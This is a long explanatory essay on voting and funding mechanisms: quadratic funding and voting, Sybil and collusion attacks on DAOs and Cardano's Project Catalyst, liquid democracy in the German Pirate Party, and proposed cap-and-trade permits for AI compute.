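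Participation has since fallen. Gitcoin's *GG22 Results & Recap* reports just over 28,000 donors in late 2024. In the quadratic rounds of October 2025, 1,286 people gave $36,657, according to Luz's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*. The matching pool for those rounds was $300,000, so each dollar donated directed about $8 of matching funds. The figures are not fully comparable, because the 2025 figures cover only two rounds and stricter checks may have removed fake donors that earlier counts included. Gitcoin has also moved away from the quadratic formula, which allocated about a sixth of the $1.8 million it distributed in that series. It distributed most of the rest through methods such as direct grants and payments for past results.

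### Discounting donors who resemble one another

The theorem also fails if donors care about each other. Miller and colleagues prove that quadratic funding then gives a project too much, because donors count their friends' benefit as well as their own. In one of their examples, one project would benefit two people and another would benefit one. If that one person has enough friends who donate on their behalf, nearly all of a fixed pool goes to the second project, even though no one has cheated. A Sybil attack is the extreme case, in which the "friends" are accounts that exist only to benefit their creator.

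Under the ordinary quadratic funding formula, every pair of donors adds to the match. The proposed remedy, connection-oriented quadratic funding, instead compares pairs of groups and counts only donors who belong to one group and not the other. At Gitcoin, each project's donors form a group, and a person who gives to several projects belongs partly to each group, in proportion to how much they gave to that project.

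Suppose 100 people give $1 each to one project. Applying the published rule gives these matches before scaling.

| What else the 100 donors fund | Ordinary match | Match under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9,900 | $0 |
| All give $1 to the same second project | $9,900 | $0 |
| Half give $1 to a second project, half to a third | $9,900 | $50 |
| Each gives $1 to a different other project | $9,900 | $4,950 |

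Only the relative sizes matter, because Gitcoin scales the results to the pool. The last row shows that one person with 100 accounts could still cheat by imitating a varied crowd, but would have to give $100 to other people's projects. Giving each of those projects one cent instead would reduce the match to about $98. Gitcoin had dropped an earlier way of grouping donors because tiny donations were enough to make accounts look unrelated.

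An earlier version of the rule had stronger mathematical guarantees against large groups. It failed because Gitcoin's donors overlapped so much that the rule discounted every contribution, and all projects received similar amounts.

Round managers could choose the old rule, the new one or a blend. They used the new rule or a blend in 32 of 38 rounds, and those rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. The paper's headline adoption rate of 89 percent is closer to the share of money than to the share of rounds, which is 84 percent.

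Miller and colleagues interviewed eight managers who volunteered their time and did not work for Gitcoin. Six complained that ordinary quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects. All eight thought the new rule distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because a donation no longer guaranteed a larger match. One pointed out that the new rule penalises people who independently conclude that the same projects deliver results, as in the second row of the table.

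The researchers also simulated 25 donors in five groups deciding how much to give one project. The new rule produced at least as much total benefit as the old one at every level of mutual concern they tried. But the simulation had an unlimited matching pool, so it left out the competition between projects that causes much of the trouble at Gitcoin. The interviews are better evidence that managers liked the rule than that it picked better projects. Weyl helped invent quadratic funding, and one of the paper's authors worked part-time at Gitcoin while designing the final version of the rule.

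### Trading votes

Real people can get the same advantage as fake accounts by trading favours. Optimism, a blockchain network, pays projects retroactively for work that has proved useful. Selected members called badgeholders divide the money, so nobody can vote twice. They used quadratic voting in the first round. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows how two badgeholders could still gain by colluding.

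Suppose two voters have 100 credits each and care about different projects. Voting alone, each gives their project √100, or 10 votes. If each puts 50 credits on their own project and 50 on the other's, each project gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1 votes. Both voters have increased their project's votes by a factor of √2 without using more credits. A ring of n voters who split their credits evenly across n projects gains a factor of √n, so with 100 voters, each project would get ten times as many votes as its supporter could give it alone.

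Either partner can betray the other by accepting the votes and spending all their credits on their own project. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the voters often, so that nobody can count on future favours. Frequent replacement would also lose people who have learned to judge the projects.

Optimism later paid projects according to the average vote, and then according to versions of the median. Both methods also have weaknesses. If the average counts only people who voted on a project, an opponent can lower it by casting a vote close to zero. A single vote can also sharply lower the median. If four people vote 0 and four vote 100, the median is 50, but one more vote of 0 lowers it to 0.

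In 10,000 simulated rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects, attacks distorted the results far less under quadratic voting than under the other two methods. But the attackers split their votes between favourites under quadratic voting, while under the other methods they put almost everything on one project and token amounts on the rest. The size of the difference is therefore weak evidence about the rules themselves. The Optimism Foundation partly funded the work.

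### Square roots of token holdings

Some DAOs limit large holders' voting power by giving each member votes equal to the square root of their token balance, so a wallet with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) calculates what happens when a large holder opens more wallets.

Each wallet costs something in transaction fees, say c tokens. A wallet that holds w tokens casts √w votes and costs w + c in total, so the attacker wants to maximise

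√w / (w + c)

The attacker gets the most votes by putting as many tokens in each wallet as the wallet costs (w = c), so half the budget goes to fees and half stays in the wallets. This yields 1/(2√c) votes per token, however many tokens the attacker has. If a wallet costs a quarter of a token, someone with 10,000 tokens can fill 20,000 wallets with a quarter of a token each and cast 10,000 votes, or one per token.

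Doubling the cost of a wallet reduces the attacker's votes by only 29 percent, and doubling the attacker's budget still doubles the votes. Bennett and colleagues prove a similar result for every rule that assigns votes based only on a wallet's balance, including those that use cube roots or logarithms.

They then recalculated the ten most recent completed proposals at each of five DAOs under several rules. For each one, they worked out what it would cost an attacker to match all the votes members had cast.

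| DAO | One token, one vote | Square root, with many wallets | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

Square-root voting therefore makes these DAOs much easier to capture than ordinary token voting does. Honest members keep their tokens in one wallet and lose most of their votes, while the attacker loses very few. At Uniswap, the same $74,900 in a single wallet would buy only 0.38 percent of the votes needed.

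These attacks are hypothetical, calculated from past votes, and the study assumes that members would not respond. In practice, members might notice thousands of new wallets and turn out to vote, or split their own tokens too. If everyone split their tokens perfectly, the DAO would be back to one token, one vote, but with large fees.

### Cardano's cube root

Cardano, another blockchain, tried a rule of this kind in Project Catalyst, its grants programme. Voters normally get one vote for each unit of ada, Cardano's currency. For Fund 14, whose vote ran from 22 September to 6 October 2025, Project Catalyst's *Fund parameters* set each wallet's votes at the cube root of its ada. A wallet with a million ada would have 100 votes, and one with a thousand would have 10. An owner who split the million ada evenly over a thousand wallets would have 10,000 votes.

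Members saw this at once. In the forum thread *Fund 14* (2025), one wrote that they would have registered a dozen small wallets if they had understood the plan, and others described a surge of new wallets that looked automated. An organiser said there was no evidence of malicious behaviour. Voters also received contradictory information about whether the cube root would count. One official page ranked projects by the plain number of yes votes, while an organiser wrote in the thread that the adjusted tally would decide the outcome.

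In the end, the organisers went back to one ada, one vote. A project needed support equal to 1 percent of all registered ada, including the holdings of people who didn't vote. Project Catalyst's *Fund15 goes multi-chain* explains that with the cube root, only 26 of nearly 1,200 projects would have passed this threshold, leaving 7 million ada unspent. The organisers say 122 projects were funded, but the official results Ribar announced in *The Moment We've All Been Waiting For* list 131, chosen by 4,893 wallets.

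The research group Photrek, in *Catalyst F14 Voting*, blames a miscalculated threshold and asks why the organisers didn't drop the threshold and keep the cube root for ranking. It also objects to calling the method quadratic voting. A voter in Fund 14 could give their full voting weight to every project they liked, whereas quadratic voting gives people a limited budget, so they have to choose. Fund 14 is therefore poor evidence about quadratic voting, but it shows how easily a new formula can clash with an old rule that nobody thought to change. It also shows that the organisers could override the announced method after seeing its results.

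Fund 15 was to use the cube root with a threshold based on active voters, but it never reached a vote. In February 2026 the programme began moving to the Cardano Foundation and cancelled its next two rounds. CryptoSlate's *Cardano just paused the program that funded $150M in crypto projects* reports that 18.5 million ada set aside for Fund 15 would return to the treasury. The announcement did not list the voting method as a reason.

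### What the remedies cost

Proof-of-personhood systems aim to give each person one credential. Worldcoin scans people's bodies, BrightID uses records of who vouches for whom, and Passport collects evidence from existing accounts. Bennett and colleagues note that such systems reduce privacy, exclude people who can't or won't enrol, and still leave a market where attackers can buy credentials. In the earlier example with a pool of $7,400, 100 fake donors earned $2,966, so the fraud pays if an identity costs less than about $30. AI systems that can pass as people may lower the price of an identity. A city can check names against its voter roll, as Harlem's organisers did, but a platform with anonymous donors around the world has no equivalent list.

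Even a perfect identity check would not stop Optimism's badgeholders from trading votes. Secret ballots make such deals harder to enforce, because a buyer can't verify how the seller voted. Gitcoin used a secret voting system called MACI for its 2025 privacy round, which drew 7,427 votes, and credits the system with preventing bribery. The absence of known bribes is weak evidence for that claim, since there may have been no attempts. Secret voting also doesn't stop one person from using many accounts.

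Gitcoin's *Quadratic Voting* (2026) acknowledges that anonymous ballots can conflict with accountability, and cites the Colorado court ruling. Secrecy is easier to justify for private donors than for legislators, but it makes the discounts applied to similar donors hard to audit, because outsiders can't see who gave to what.

Those discounts require information about people's connections, and collecting better information is more intrusive. Gitcoin first looked at public blockchain records of the events donors had attended and the groups they had joined, but only about 20 percent of donors had any. It settled for donation records, which are less intrusive but don't show whether donors are friends or strangers with the same taste. With either kind of data, a close community loses part of its match even when it really needs the project.

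For DAOs, Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring a proposal to win two votes, one weighted by the square root of tokens and one by tokens. Someone with thousands of cheap wallets would still have to win the token vote. But large holders could again block whatever they disliked, which is much of what the square root was meant to prevent.

### Whether the money went to better projects

The best available figures on results come from Open Source Observer, which followed 50 software projects that had received significant funding over several Gitcoin rounds. For every $1 million in grants since 2019, the projects had about seven full-time developers still working on them. Open Source Observer calls its results a likely upper bound. The projects were already successful fundraisers, and some of the developers would have stayed without the grants. The figures also lack a comparison with similar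 projects that a committee funded or that received nothing.

Gitcoin's managers disagree about what popularity indicates. One told Miller and colleagues that donors choose projects they already know, which favours good marketing over good work. Another had seen heavily promoted projects lose support after a round or two because they didn't deliver. If that is common, repeated rounds may correct mistakes that a single round would not, but the interviews can't show how often it happens.

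In the 2025 series, the operator of one quadratic round reported that donors' choices largely matched expert evaluations. This suggests that the donors chose well, but if the two groups usually agree, an expert panel could have made similar choices without having to detect fake accounts. Comparing the two methods therefore requires cases where they disagree, and Gitcoin has begun to collect relevant data. In the same series, it reported that 50 evaluators had made about 500 assessments across 98 code repositories. If enough of those projects also took part in quadratic rounds, researchers could follow the ones that donors and evaluators ranked differently and check which group's favourites people still used a few years later.

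## Liquid democracy in political parties

Gitcoin's managers are unsure whether ordinary donors or experts choose better projects. Liquid democracy leaves that question to each member, who decides issue by issue whether to vote or to hand the vote to somebody who knows more. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, suggested votes that delegates could pass on in 1884. In 1969 the economist James Miller proposed separate delegates for separate issues, whom voters could dismiss at any time. Nobody had a practical way to count such votes before the internet. The largest political organisation to try it is the German Pirate Party, according to Deseriis (2022), in *Is Liquid Democracy Compatible with Representative Democracy?*

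### Delegation, chains and recall

The Pirate Party used a program called LiquidFeedback, which let members delegate their vote on everything, on one subject such as health, or on a single issue. The narrower delegation took precedence. Chains of delegation could be any length. Members could take back their vote by cancelling the delegation or, for a single issue, by voting on it themselves.

Suppose ten members are deciding on a health policy. Ana has delegated everything to Ben. Ben, Carla and Dev have delegated health to Erik, and Erik has delegated this issue to Fatma, a nurse. The other four members vote for themselves. Fatma casts six of the ten votes, although only Erik chose her. The table shows the result if she votes yes and the other four vote no.

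| Who steps in | Votes Fatma casts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | passes 6–4 |
| Ana votes in person | 5 | tied 5–5 |
| Ben votes in person, taking Ana's vote with him | 4 | fails 4–6 |
| Erik votes in person | 1 | fails 1–9 |

Fatma can lose her power at any moment, but only if somebody further up the chain is paying attention.

### Whether delegation improves decisions

Most of the theory covers questions with a right answer, such as which of two policies will make a country richer. Delegation moves votes to people who are more likely to be right, but it also reduces the number of independent opinions. If members are right more often than not and their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel out, and the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right.

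Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, describe a group in which one member is right 80 percent of the time and everyone else two-thirds of the time. If all the others delegate to that member, the group is right 80 percent of the time, whatever its size. If everybody votes, a group of five is right about 83 percent of the time and a group of 101 more than 99.9 percent. Delegation does better in a small group of poorly informed people. If the others are right only 55 percent of the time, a group of five that votes directly is right about 69 percent of the time, but a group of 101 is right about 86 percent of the time.

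Kahng and his co-authors make the generous assumption that people delegate only to acquaintances who are better informed than themselves. They set two requirements: delegation should noticeably improve decisions in at least some large groups, and any loss compared with direct voting should shrink to nothing as groups grow. They prove that no rule can guarantee both if each person applies it alone, without knowing what the others are doing, because in some social networks a few people end up with too many votes. A central authority can meet both requirements, under mild assumptions about the voters, by capping the number of votes each delegate may hold.

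That proof relies on the least favourable networks. Procaccia also co-wrote a more optimistic reply. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, let people delegate to anyone and prove that delegation meets versions of both requirements under three patterns of behaviour:

- Everyone is equally likely to delegate, and always picks somebody better informed.
- Poorly informed people delegate more often, but pick a delegate at random.
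- Everyone is equally likely to delegate, and somewhat favours better-informed people.

In each case, the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and the people who cast the votes are better informed than the group as a whole. The disagreement is therefore largely about how people find their delegates. None of the three patterns accounts for fame, which can attract votes whether or not the famous person is well informed. A party with a few well-known members may be closer to the example with one dominant expert.

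Even many delegates can be wrong together if the same news misleads them. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, study votes delegated before a public report comes out. Suppose the report is equally likely to be sound or misleading. Experts are right 95 percent of the time after a sound report and 45 percent after a misleading one, while ordinary members are right 60 percent of the time either way. The experts are better on average, at 70 percent, but a large group that spreads its votes over many of them will almost always be wrong after a misleading report. If the members voted directly, the majority would almost always be right after either kind of report.

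Gilbert and colleagues prove that choosing delegates by their average competence can cause this kind of harm. Their safest remedy is to delegate only to people who would do better in both cases. Members can also take back their votes when the report appears, if they notice it in time.

### Experiments on delegation

Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues found in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes* (2023) that delegation can produce better or worse decisions than either direct or representative democracy, depending on how voters expect one another to behave. Experiments can test which outcome is more likely.

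Alessandra Casella, who co-wrote the California study of quadratic voting, also worked on the most detailed test, *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022). The paper proves that when everyone knows who the experts are, some amount of delegation always beats having everybody vote, though the right amount is small. In the laboratory experiment, 300 people, mostly students, guessed which of two boxes held a prize. Each received a hint and learned how reliable it was, which was 70 percent for experts and anywhere from 50 to 70 percent for the others. In some rounds the non-experts could delegate to an expert, and in others they could abstain. The table shows what theory predicts if people use each option as well as possible.

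| | Group of 5, one expert | Group of 15, three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions if everyone votes | 71.7 percent | 83.2 percent |
| Right decisions with delegation | 73.1 percent | 84.3 percent |
| Right decisions with abstention | 72.4 percent | 84.9 percent |
| Non-experts who should delegate | 22 percent | 16 percent |
| Non-experts who should abstain | 40 percent | 40 percent |

People delegated between two and three and a half times as often as they should have, but they abstained about as often as they should. Delegation and universal voting led to the same decision more than 70 percent of the time, so the differences in accuracy were too small to be statistically significant. The researchers resampled the participants' choices to simulate 100,000 repeats of the experiment, and looked only at decisions where the two methods disagreed. Universal voting was right more often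 in 70 percent of the repeats with groups of 5 and 67 percent of those with groups of 15. With groups of 5, the most likely result was that universal voting was right in 54 percent of these disagreements and delegation in 46 percent. Since the methods disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, delegation lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points overall.

Exact percentages might have encouraged people to compare themselves with the expert and forget about everyone else. In a second experiment, 550 online participants judged which way dots were moving, without knowing exactly how accurate they or the experts were. Delegation was still at least 60 percent more common than abstention. Universal voting was right more often than delegation in 87 to 97 percent of simulated repeats, depending on group size.

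The experts in the second experiment were only slightly better than the others, with 63 percent of answers right against 58 percent in the smaller groups. A party's specialists may know far more, but Mooers and colleagues calculated that even with an expert who is right 90 percent of the time in a group of five, delegation and abstention both improve accuracy by 14 percent. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) finds on theoretical grounds that abstaining with some of one's votes works better than delegating them. This weakens the case for liquid democracy, since most voting systems already let people abstain.

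Participants in both experiments were strangers, and the computer assigned each delegated vote to a random expert. Party members, by contrast, choose a particular person, often one they know. Mooers and colleagues cite a smaller experiment by Adam Berinsky and co-authors, in which members of real groups delegated general-knowledge questions to one another. There were encouraging signs that people chose delegates who knew more, but the groups' answers did not improve significantly.

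### LiquidFeedback in the Pirate Party

The Pirate Party began in 2006 as a campaign for internet freedom. Every member could vote at its conventions, which became hard to run when membership grew tenfold in 2009. The Berlin branch began testing LiquidFeedback in January 2010, and the national party launched its own system that August.

A proposal needed a minimum level of support to go forward. Members then suggested amendments, which the author could accept or refuse, and dissatisfied members could submit a rival proposal. After a period in which nobody could change the text, members and delegates voted.

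Votes on the platform were only advice to the party convention. Swierczek (2011), one of LiquidFeedback's developers, explains in *5 years of Liquid Democracy in Germany* that the Berlin branch had wanted binding results but thought it would be illegal to impose them on the party's existing bodies. He reports that more than 3,000 members registered in the two months before the next national convention, which adopted 28 proposals that had succeeded on the platform. The people Deseriis interviewed agreed that these motions were better than ones drafted elsewhere, but the interviewees included the platform's most powerful delegate and the man who had coordinated its national launch.

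Berlin members then proposed replacing the conventions with a permanent online assembly, which would have let the party make binding decisions through LiquidFeedback. Most of the national board opposed the idea. The Bavarian branch feared that the Berliners would take over the party because they knew the software best, and its members blocked the change at a convention in May 2013. The party failed to enter the national parliament that September, soon faded from German politics, and eventually shut the platform down.

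### Secret ballots and traceable delegates

Members can hold a delegate to account only if they know how the delegate voted, but voters normally have a secret ballot. LiquidFeedback's developers ruled out secret voting because they thought nobody could check an electronic count without seeing who had cast each vote. The program therefore showed every vote and delegation to all users.

Many members objected to what they saw as a database of political opinions, which party leaders or government agencies might exploit. As a compromise, members could sign up with a one-time code and an invented name. The code prevented double registration, but other members could no longer check that each vote came from a real person. Swierczek argued that the party would have to give up either anonymity or its hope of making binding decisions online.

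The Colorado judge's reasoning against secret ballots for legislators is harder to apply to a Pirate Party member, who might be a private voter on one issue and represent 50 people on the next. Deseriis points out that parliaments usually record votes on policy but often fill their own offices by secret ballot. A party could similarly publish delegates' votes and hide who chose them, though this would make it harder to verify how many votes each delegate held.

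### The most powerful delegates

The platform's open records allowed unusually detailed research. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals between August 2010 and November 2013. The platform had 13,836 registered users, who made 14,964 delegations over the period. Most voters received no delegations, while 38 people held more than 100 at some point. Delegations became more unequally distributed over time.

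According to Deseriis, the five delegates with the most delegations cast about a third of the votes in 2010 and up to half in 2011, partly because fewer members were voting themselves. The most powerful delegate was Martin Haase, a linguistics professor who held no party office but had about 150 delegations. The magazine *Der Spiegel* described his vote as "like a decree". Haase says he lost many delegations at least twice after unpopular decisions, so members' ability to withdraw them had some effect.

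Powerful delegates mostly sided with the majority of other voters. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes from the count, 84.9 percent of results stayed the same. These delegates reversed the result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided. The researchers attribute this restraint to careful choice of delegates, public voting and the threat of recall.

The recount probably understates the delegates' influence, because they also helped decide which proposals gathered enough support to reach a vote. It also doesn't show whether delegated votes made the other 15 percent of results better or worse. People became more critical with experience, and their approval rate in direct votes fell from about 80 percent to below 50. With delegated votes included, approval stayed near 70 percent. Kling and colleagues consider this a stabilising effect, since many proposals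 needed a two-thirds majority. It could also mean that delegates passed proposals that experienced voters would have rejected.

Activity on the platform rose after the party won 8.9 percent of the vote in Berlin's 2011 election. It fell after a party congress later that year, amid arguments over whether it was democratic for delegates to hold so much power. Deseriis writes that 10 percent of members ever opened an account, which seems too low for a party that had 13,836 accounts and peaked at just over 30,000 members. But only 3,658 people voted more than ten times. Of the 3,600 members registered in 2010 and 2011, only 673 had delegated a vote.

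### Which failures came from the rule

Votes became concentrated because LiquidFeedback set no limit on how many a delegate could hold. The design of the system probably also caused some of the low participation, because choosing and monitoring delegates takes effort. The feud between Berlin and Bavaria and the party's defeat in 2013 are poor evidence against delegation. The platform's votes were only advisory, so its record can't show how binding liquid democracy would have worked. Their advisory status may even have discouraged people from taking part.

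The conflict between delegates and elected leaders is harder to classify. Board member Andreas Popp asked why members who trusted the delegates so much hadn't elected them to the board. Deseriis thinks such conflicts are likely wherever an organisation gives real power to both kinds of representative.

Italy's Five Star Movement had similar conflicts without delegation. Its members voted directly on Rousseau, a platform run by a private association, and the leaders chose the questions. In 2017 the movement's founder, Beppe Grillo, annulled an online vote that had picked a candidate for mayor of Genoa. Members also voted on major decisions. In September 2019 nearly 80,000 voted on forming a government with the Democratic Party, and 79 percent approved. The movement was the largest party in Italy's 2018 election, so online voting doesn't necessarily ruin a party. But Grillo's override suggests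 leaders may resist online votes whether or not members can delegate.

Other German trials had problems with fake identities. A parliamentary committee on the internet invited the public to contribute through a rival program, Adhocracy, and let anyone register. The administrators switched off delegation so that nobody could collect votes from invented accounts but, as Swierczek notes, people could still vote directly from several accounts. Trials by the Social Democrats and the Left Party had the same weakness.

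A company can easily check who its employees are. Google tested liquid democracy on its internal network for three years, but Mooers and colleagues describe the issues put to a vote as minor communal decisions, which gave staff little reason to compete for delegated votes.

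## Tradeable permits for AI computing power

A permit market depends on measuring something physical, whereas voting systems depend on knowing who each participant is. Some writers think compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, is a suitable quantity to measure. Two proposals from early 2026 would make companies hold permits for it. One covers training and is meant to make AI safer. The other covers only the running of finished models and is meant to save energy and help small companies.

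### A cap on high-stakes training

Joel Christoph made the safety proposal, a five-step scheme, for the World Economic Forum in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. He cites the 47 percent fall in emissions under the European carbon market, although the market probably caused less than half of it.

1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, based on how much compute they use and other signs of what the model will be able to do.
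2. It caps the total compute for those runs over a period and issues permits in units of compute, at least partly by auction.
3. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Their findings set a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs.
4. Developers trade permits.
5. The regulator audits runs at random and imposes escalating penalties.

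Auction revenue would help pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them.

Suppose two developers each plan a run of 20 units, and permits cost $2 million each. The careful developer has a multiplier of 0.5, so it needs 10 permits and pays $20 million. The careless one has a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 30 permits and pays $60 million. It therefore has a reason to spend up to $40 million on safeguards that would lower its multiplier to 0.5.

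The multiplier also changes how much compute the cap allows. If every developer has a multiplier of 0.5, 100 permits cover 200 units of training, and if every developer has 1.5, they cover about 67. The scheme therefore caps compute weighted by estimated risk. This is sensible if the estimates are right, but evaluators who set multipliers too low could double the amount of training without anyone changing the cap.

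Trading may also work against safety. Ten training runs of 10 units each need as many permits as one run of 100 units. If the greatest danger comes from the most capable model, the large run is more dangerous, and trade makes it more likely because the most ambitious developer will often pay the most for permits. A limit on run size would prevent such a run, but it would work equally well without a market.

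### Free permits for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want AI companies to compute more efficiently, which would reduce emissions and let small companies earn money by selling spare permits. They exempt training because they think capping it would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". The exemption is large, since they estimate that OpenAI needs around 10²⁷ operations a year to answer its users' prompts and that a single leading training run will soon need as many.

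Each company would receive free permits according to a formula:

permits = output × benchmark × adjustment factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation. The adjustment factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that uses hydropower or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before. Companies could save unused permits for later years.

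Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing, and the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computing. Each company receives 100 permits. One uses 80 units of power and sells its 20 spare permits to the other, which uses 120. If both then double their computing, each receives 200 permits. Their combined power use rises from 200 units to 400, and both still comply.

Permits that grow with output therefore don't cap anything. Bornstein and Bedi's formula sets an efficiency standard, much like the output-based allocation in China's carbon market. A regulator could turn it into a cap by scaling everyone's permits down to a fixed total, as the EU does, but the formula doesn't include that step.

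Bornstein and Bedi measure output in operations, which causes another problem. Customers want the cement a cement plant makes, but nobody wants operations for their own sake. If the efficient company rewrites its software to give the same answers with half the operations, it receives 50 permits and needs 40, leaving 10 to sell instead of 20. It might still do this to save electricity, but the permit scheme discourages it. Their main example of efficiency is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose savings came largely from this kind of redesign. Counting answers instead of operations would remove the penalty, but the regulator would then have to compare answers of very different quality.

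### What the proof assumes

Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company does less computing under their system than without it. In their model, a company that performs x operations suffers a loss of 1/xᵏ from imperfect performance, where k measures how quickly more computing improves results. Each operation costs a. The company therefore maximises

−1/xᵏ − ax

and performs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, that is 10.

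If the company receives permits for F operations and can sell any it doesn't use at a price b, each operation costs it a plus the b it could have earned by selling the permit. It therefore performs (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) operations. At a permit price of 0.03, it performs 5, half as many as before.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes a positive permit price. If all companies are identical and each has permits for 5 operations, they compete for permits until the price reaches 0.03. If each has permits for 10 or more, no company needs to buy any, the price is zero, and each performs 10 operations as before. The reduction comes from issuing fewer permits than companies would otherwise use, which the regulators of Europe's pilot phase failed to do.

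The proof also treats F as fixed, but under the proposed formula F rises with x. Let r be the number of permits a company receives for each one it needs. If the allocation follows current output, one more operation costs a + b(1 − r), which gives these results at the same prices.

| Allocation | Cost of another operation | Operations performed |
|---|---|---|
| No permit scheme | 0.010 | 10.0 |
| Fixed, as in the proof | 0.040 | 5.0 |
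| Grows with output, r = 0.9 | 0.013 | 8.8 |
| Grows with output, r = 1 | 0.010 | 10.0 |
| Grows with output, r = 1.1 | 0.007 | 12.0 |

Companies that beat the benchmark would compute more than they would without the scheme. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of averaging output over two years, which would delay this effect but not remove it.

A tax of 0.03 on each operation would also reduce computing to 5, regardless of the number of companies, and nobody would have to set a cap. The theorem therefore supports putting a price on computing but gives no particular reason to use permits. Bornstein and Bedi object to one such tax, on data centres' electricity, because it would treat clean and dirty power alike and encourage companies to move abroad.

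### Metering and harm

Christoph argues that compute is easy to regulate because cloud providers already record and bill it by the hour for each graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. These records are a good start, but a developer that owns its data centre isn't billed for using it. Chip-hours also don't show how many operations were performed, since chips differ in speed and rarely run at their maximum. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, notes in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that the industry hasn't yet agreed on a standard unit of compute.

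A meter also can't show what the chips are doing. Both proposals cover only some uses of compute, so inspectors would have to distinguish training a model from running it, which is hard because modern training often involves running the model many times and learning from the results. Developers can also split work to stay under a threshold, as Christoph acknowledges.

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a company emits it, so a regulator can let companies trade permits freely. The harm from sulphur dioxide depends partly on where the wind carries it, and a court struck down regional trading for that reason. The harm from compute varies far more, because the same number of operations might help someone design a drug or attack a power grid. Christoph says that "compute is not harm", and he uses the risk multiplier to correct for this.

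Bornstein and Bedi treat pollution from electricity as the relevant harm, and this varies with the power source. Europe already caps emissions from its power stations, so saving electricity in a data centre there would mostly free carbon permits for others to use.

### A cap that goes out of date

A carbon market is meant to encourage factories to find cleaner processes, but a similar efficiency gain in AI training would weaken a compute cap meant to limit dangerous capabilities. If developers found a way to train equally capable models with half the compute, the cap would become half as strict. If this happened every year, a cap that stayed at 100 units would after three years allow models that would have taken 800 units at the start. To keep pace, the regulator would have to halve the cap every year, whereas the EU's carbon cap falls each year by 4.3 percent of a fixed baseline.

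Scarce permits might even speed this up. Bornstein and Bedi credit American restrictions on chip exports with pushing Chinese developers towards efficiency, and say that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. That is encouraging for their purpose but a warning for Christoph's, because developers short of permits would have the same reason to get more out of each one.

Rapid growth makes the right cap hard to predict. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that the energy used to train leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020. If a regulator assumed that rate when setting a cap three years ahead, but energy use only doubled each year, 42 percent of the permits would go unused. A surplus of about 4 percent caused Europe's carbon price to collapse in 2006.

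### Few buyers

The American sulphur dioxide market covered about 3,200 generating units, and even the trial in Surat had 162 plants. By contrast, Christoph describes leading AI development as the work of a handful of firms. A company that buys a third of all permits can lower the price by buying fewer, and a few companies that meet at every auction can easily learn not to bid against one another.

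A large developer may also buy permits to keep them from a rival. Suppose a block of permits is worth $200 million to a newcomer, which would use it to train a model, but competition from that model would cost the leading developer $300 million in profit. The leading developer will outbid the newcomer even if it has no use for the permits. Limiting how many permits one company may hold would help, though with five buyers the limit would have to be at least a fifth of the total for all the permits to be sold.

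If permits are allocated in proportion to output, small companies get few to sell, and the likely buyers are their largest competitors. This weakens Bornstein and Bedi's hope that permits would help small companies compete.

### Leakage through downloadable models

Leakage could undo far more of the effect of a cap on AI than the 27 percent that economists predict on average for carbon. A developer outside the cap has to train a model only once, and if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people everywhere can copy it.

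Since January 2026, the best of these models have lagged the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months on an index of overall capability from the research group Epoch AI.

If an American cap delayed the leading developers by six months, but foreign developers of downloadable models stayed four months behind the leaders' original schedule, the foreign developers could release a model as good as the delayed ones, free to download, two months before the delay ended. They might slow down too if they depend on learning from the leaders' models, and test scores don't capture everything that makes a model dangerous. Still, a country with a cap would need to control chips abroad or bring other countries in. Christoph suggests a coalition whose members recognise one another's audits.

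Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy permits, so they propose giving them permits for free. Free permits may have limited leakage from Europe's carbon market. But free permits address only a company's reason to move, and don't affect foreign competitors that were never under the cap.

### The lesson from bank capital

Christoph defends the risk multiplier by pointing to banking, where regulators already adjust requirements for risk. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses when loans go bad. Under the basic international rule, a €100 million loan needs €8 million of capital at a risk weight of 100 percent, and €4 million at 50 percent. A lower weight lets a bank lend more with the same capital, just as a lower multiplier would let a developer train more with the same permits.

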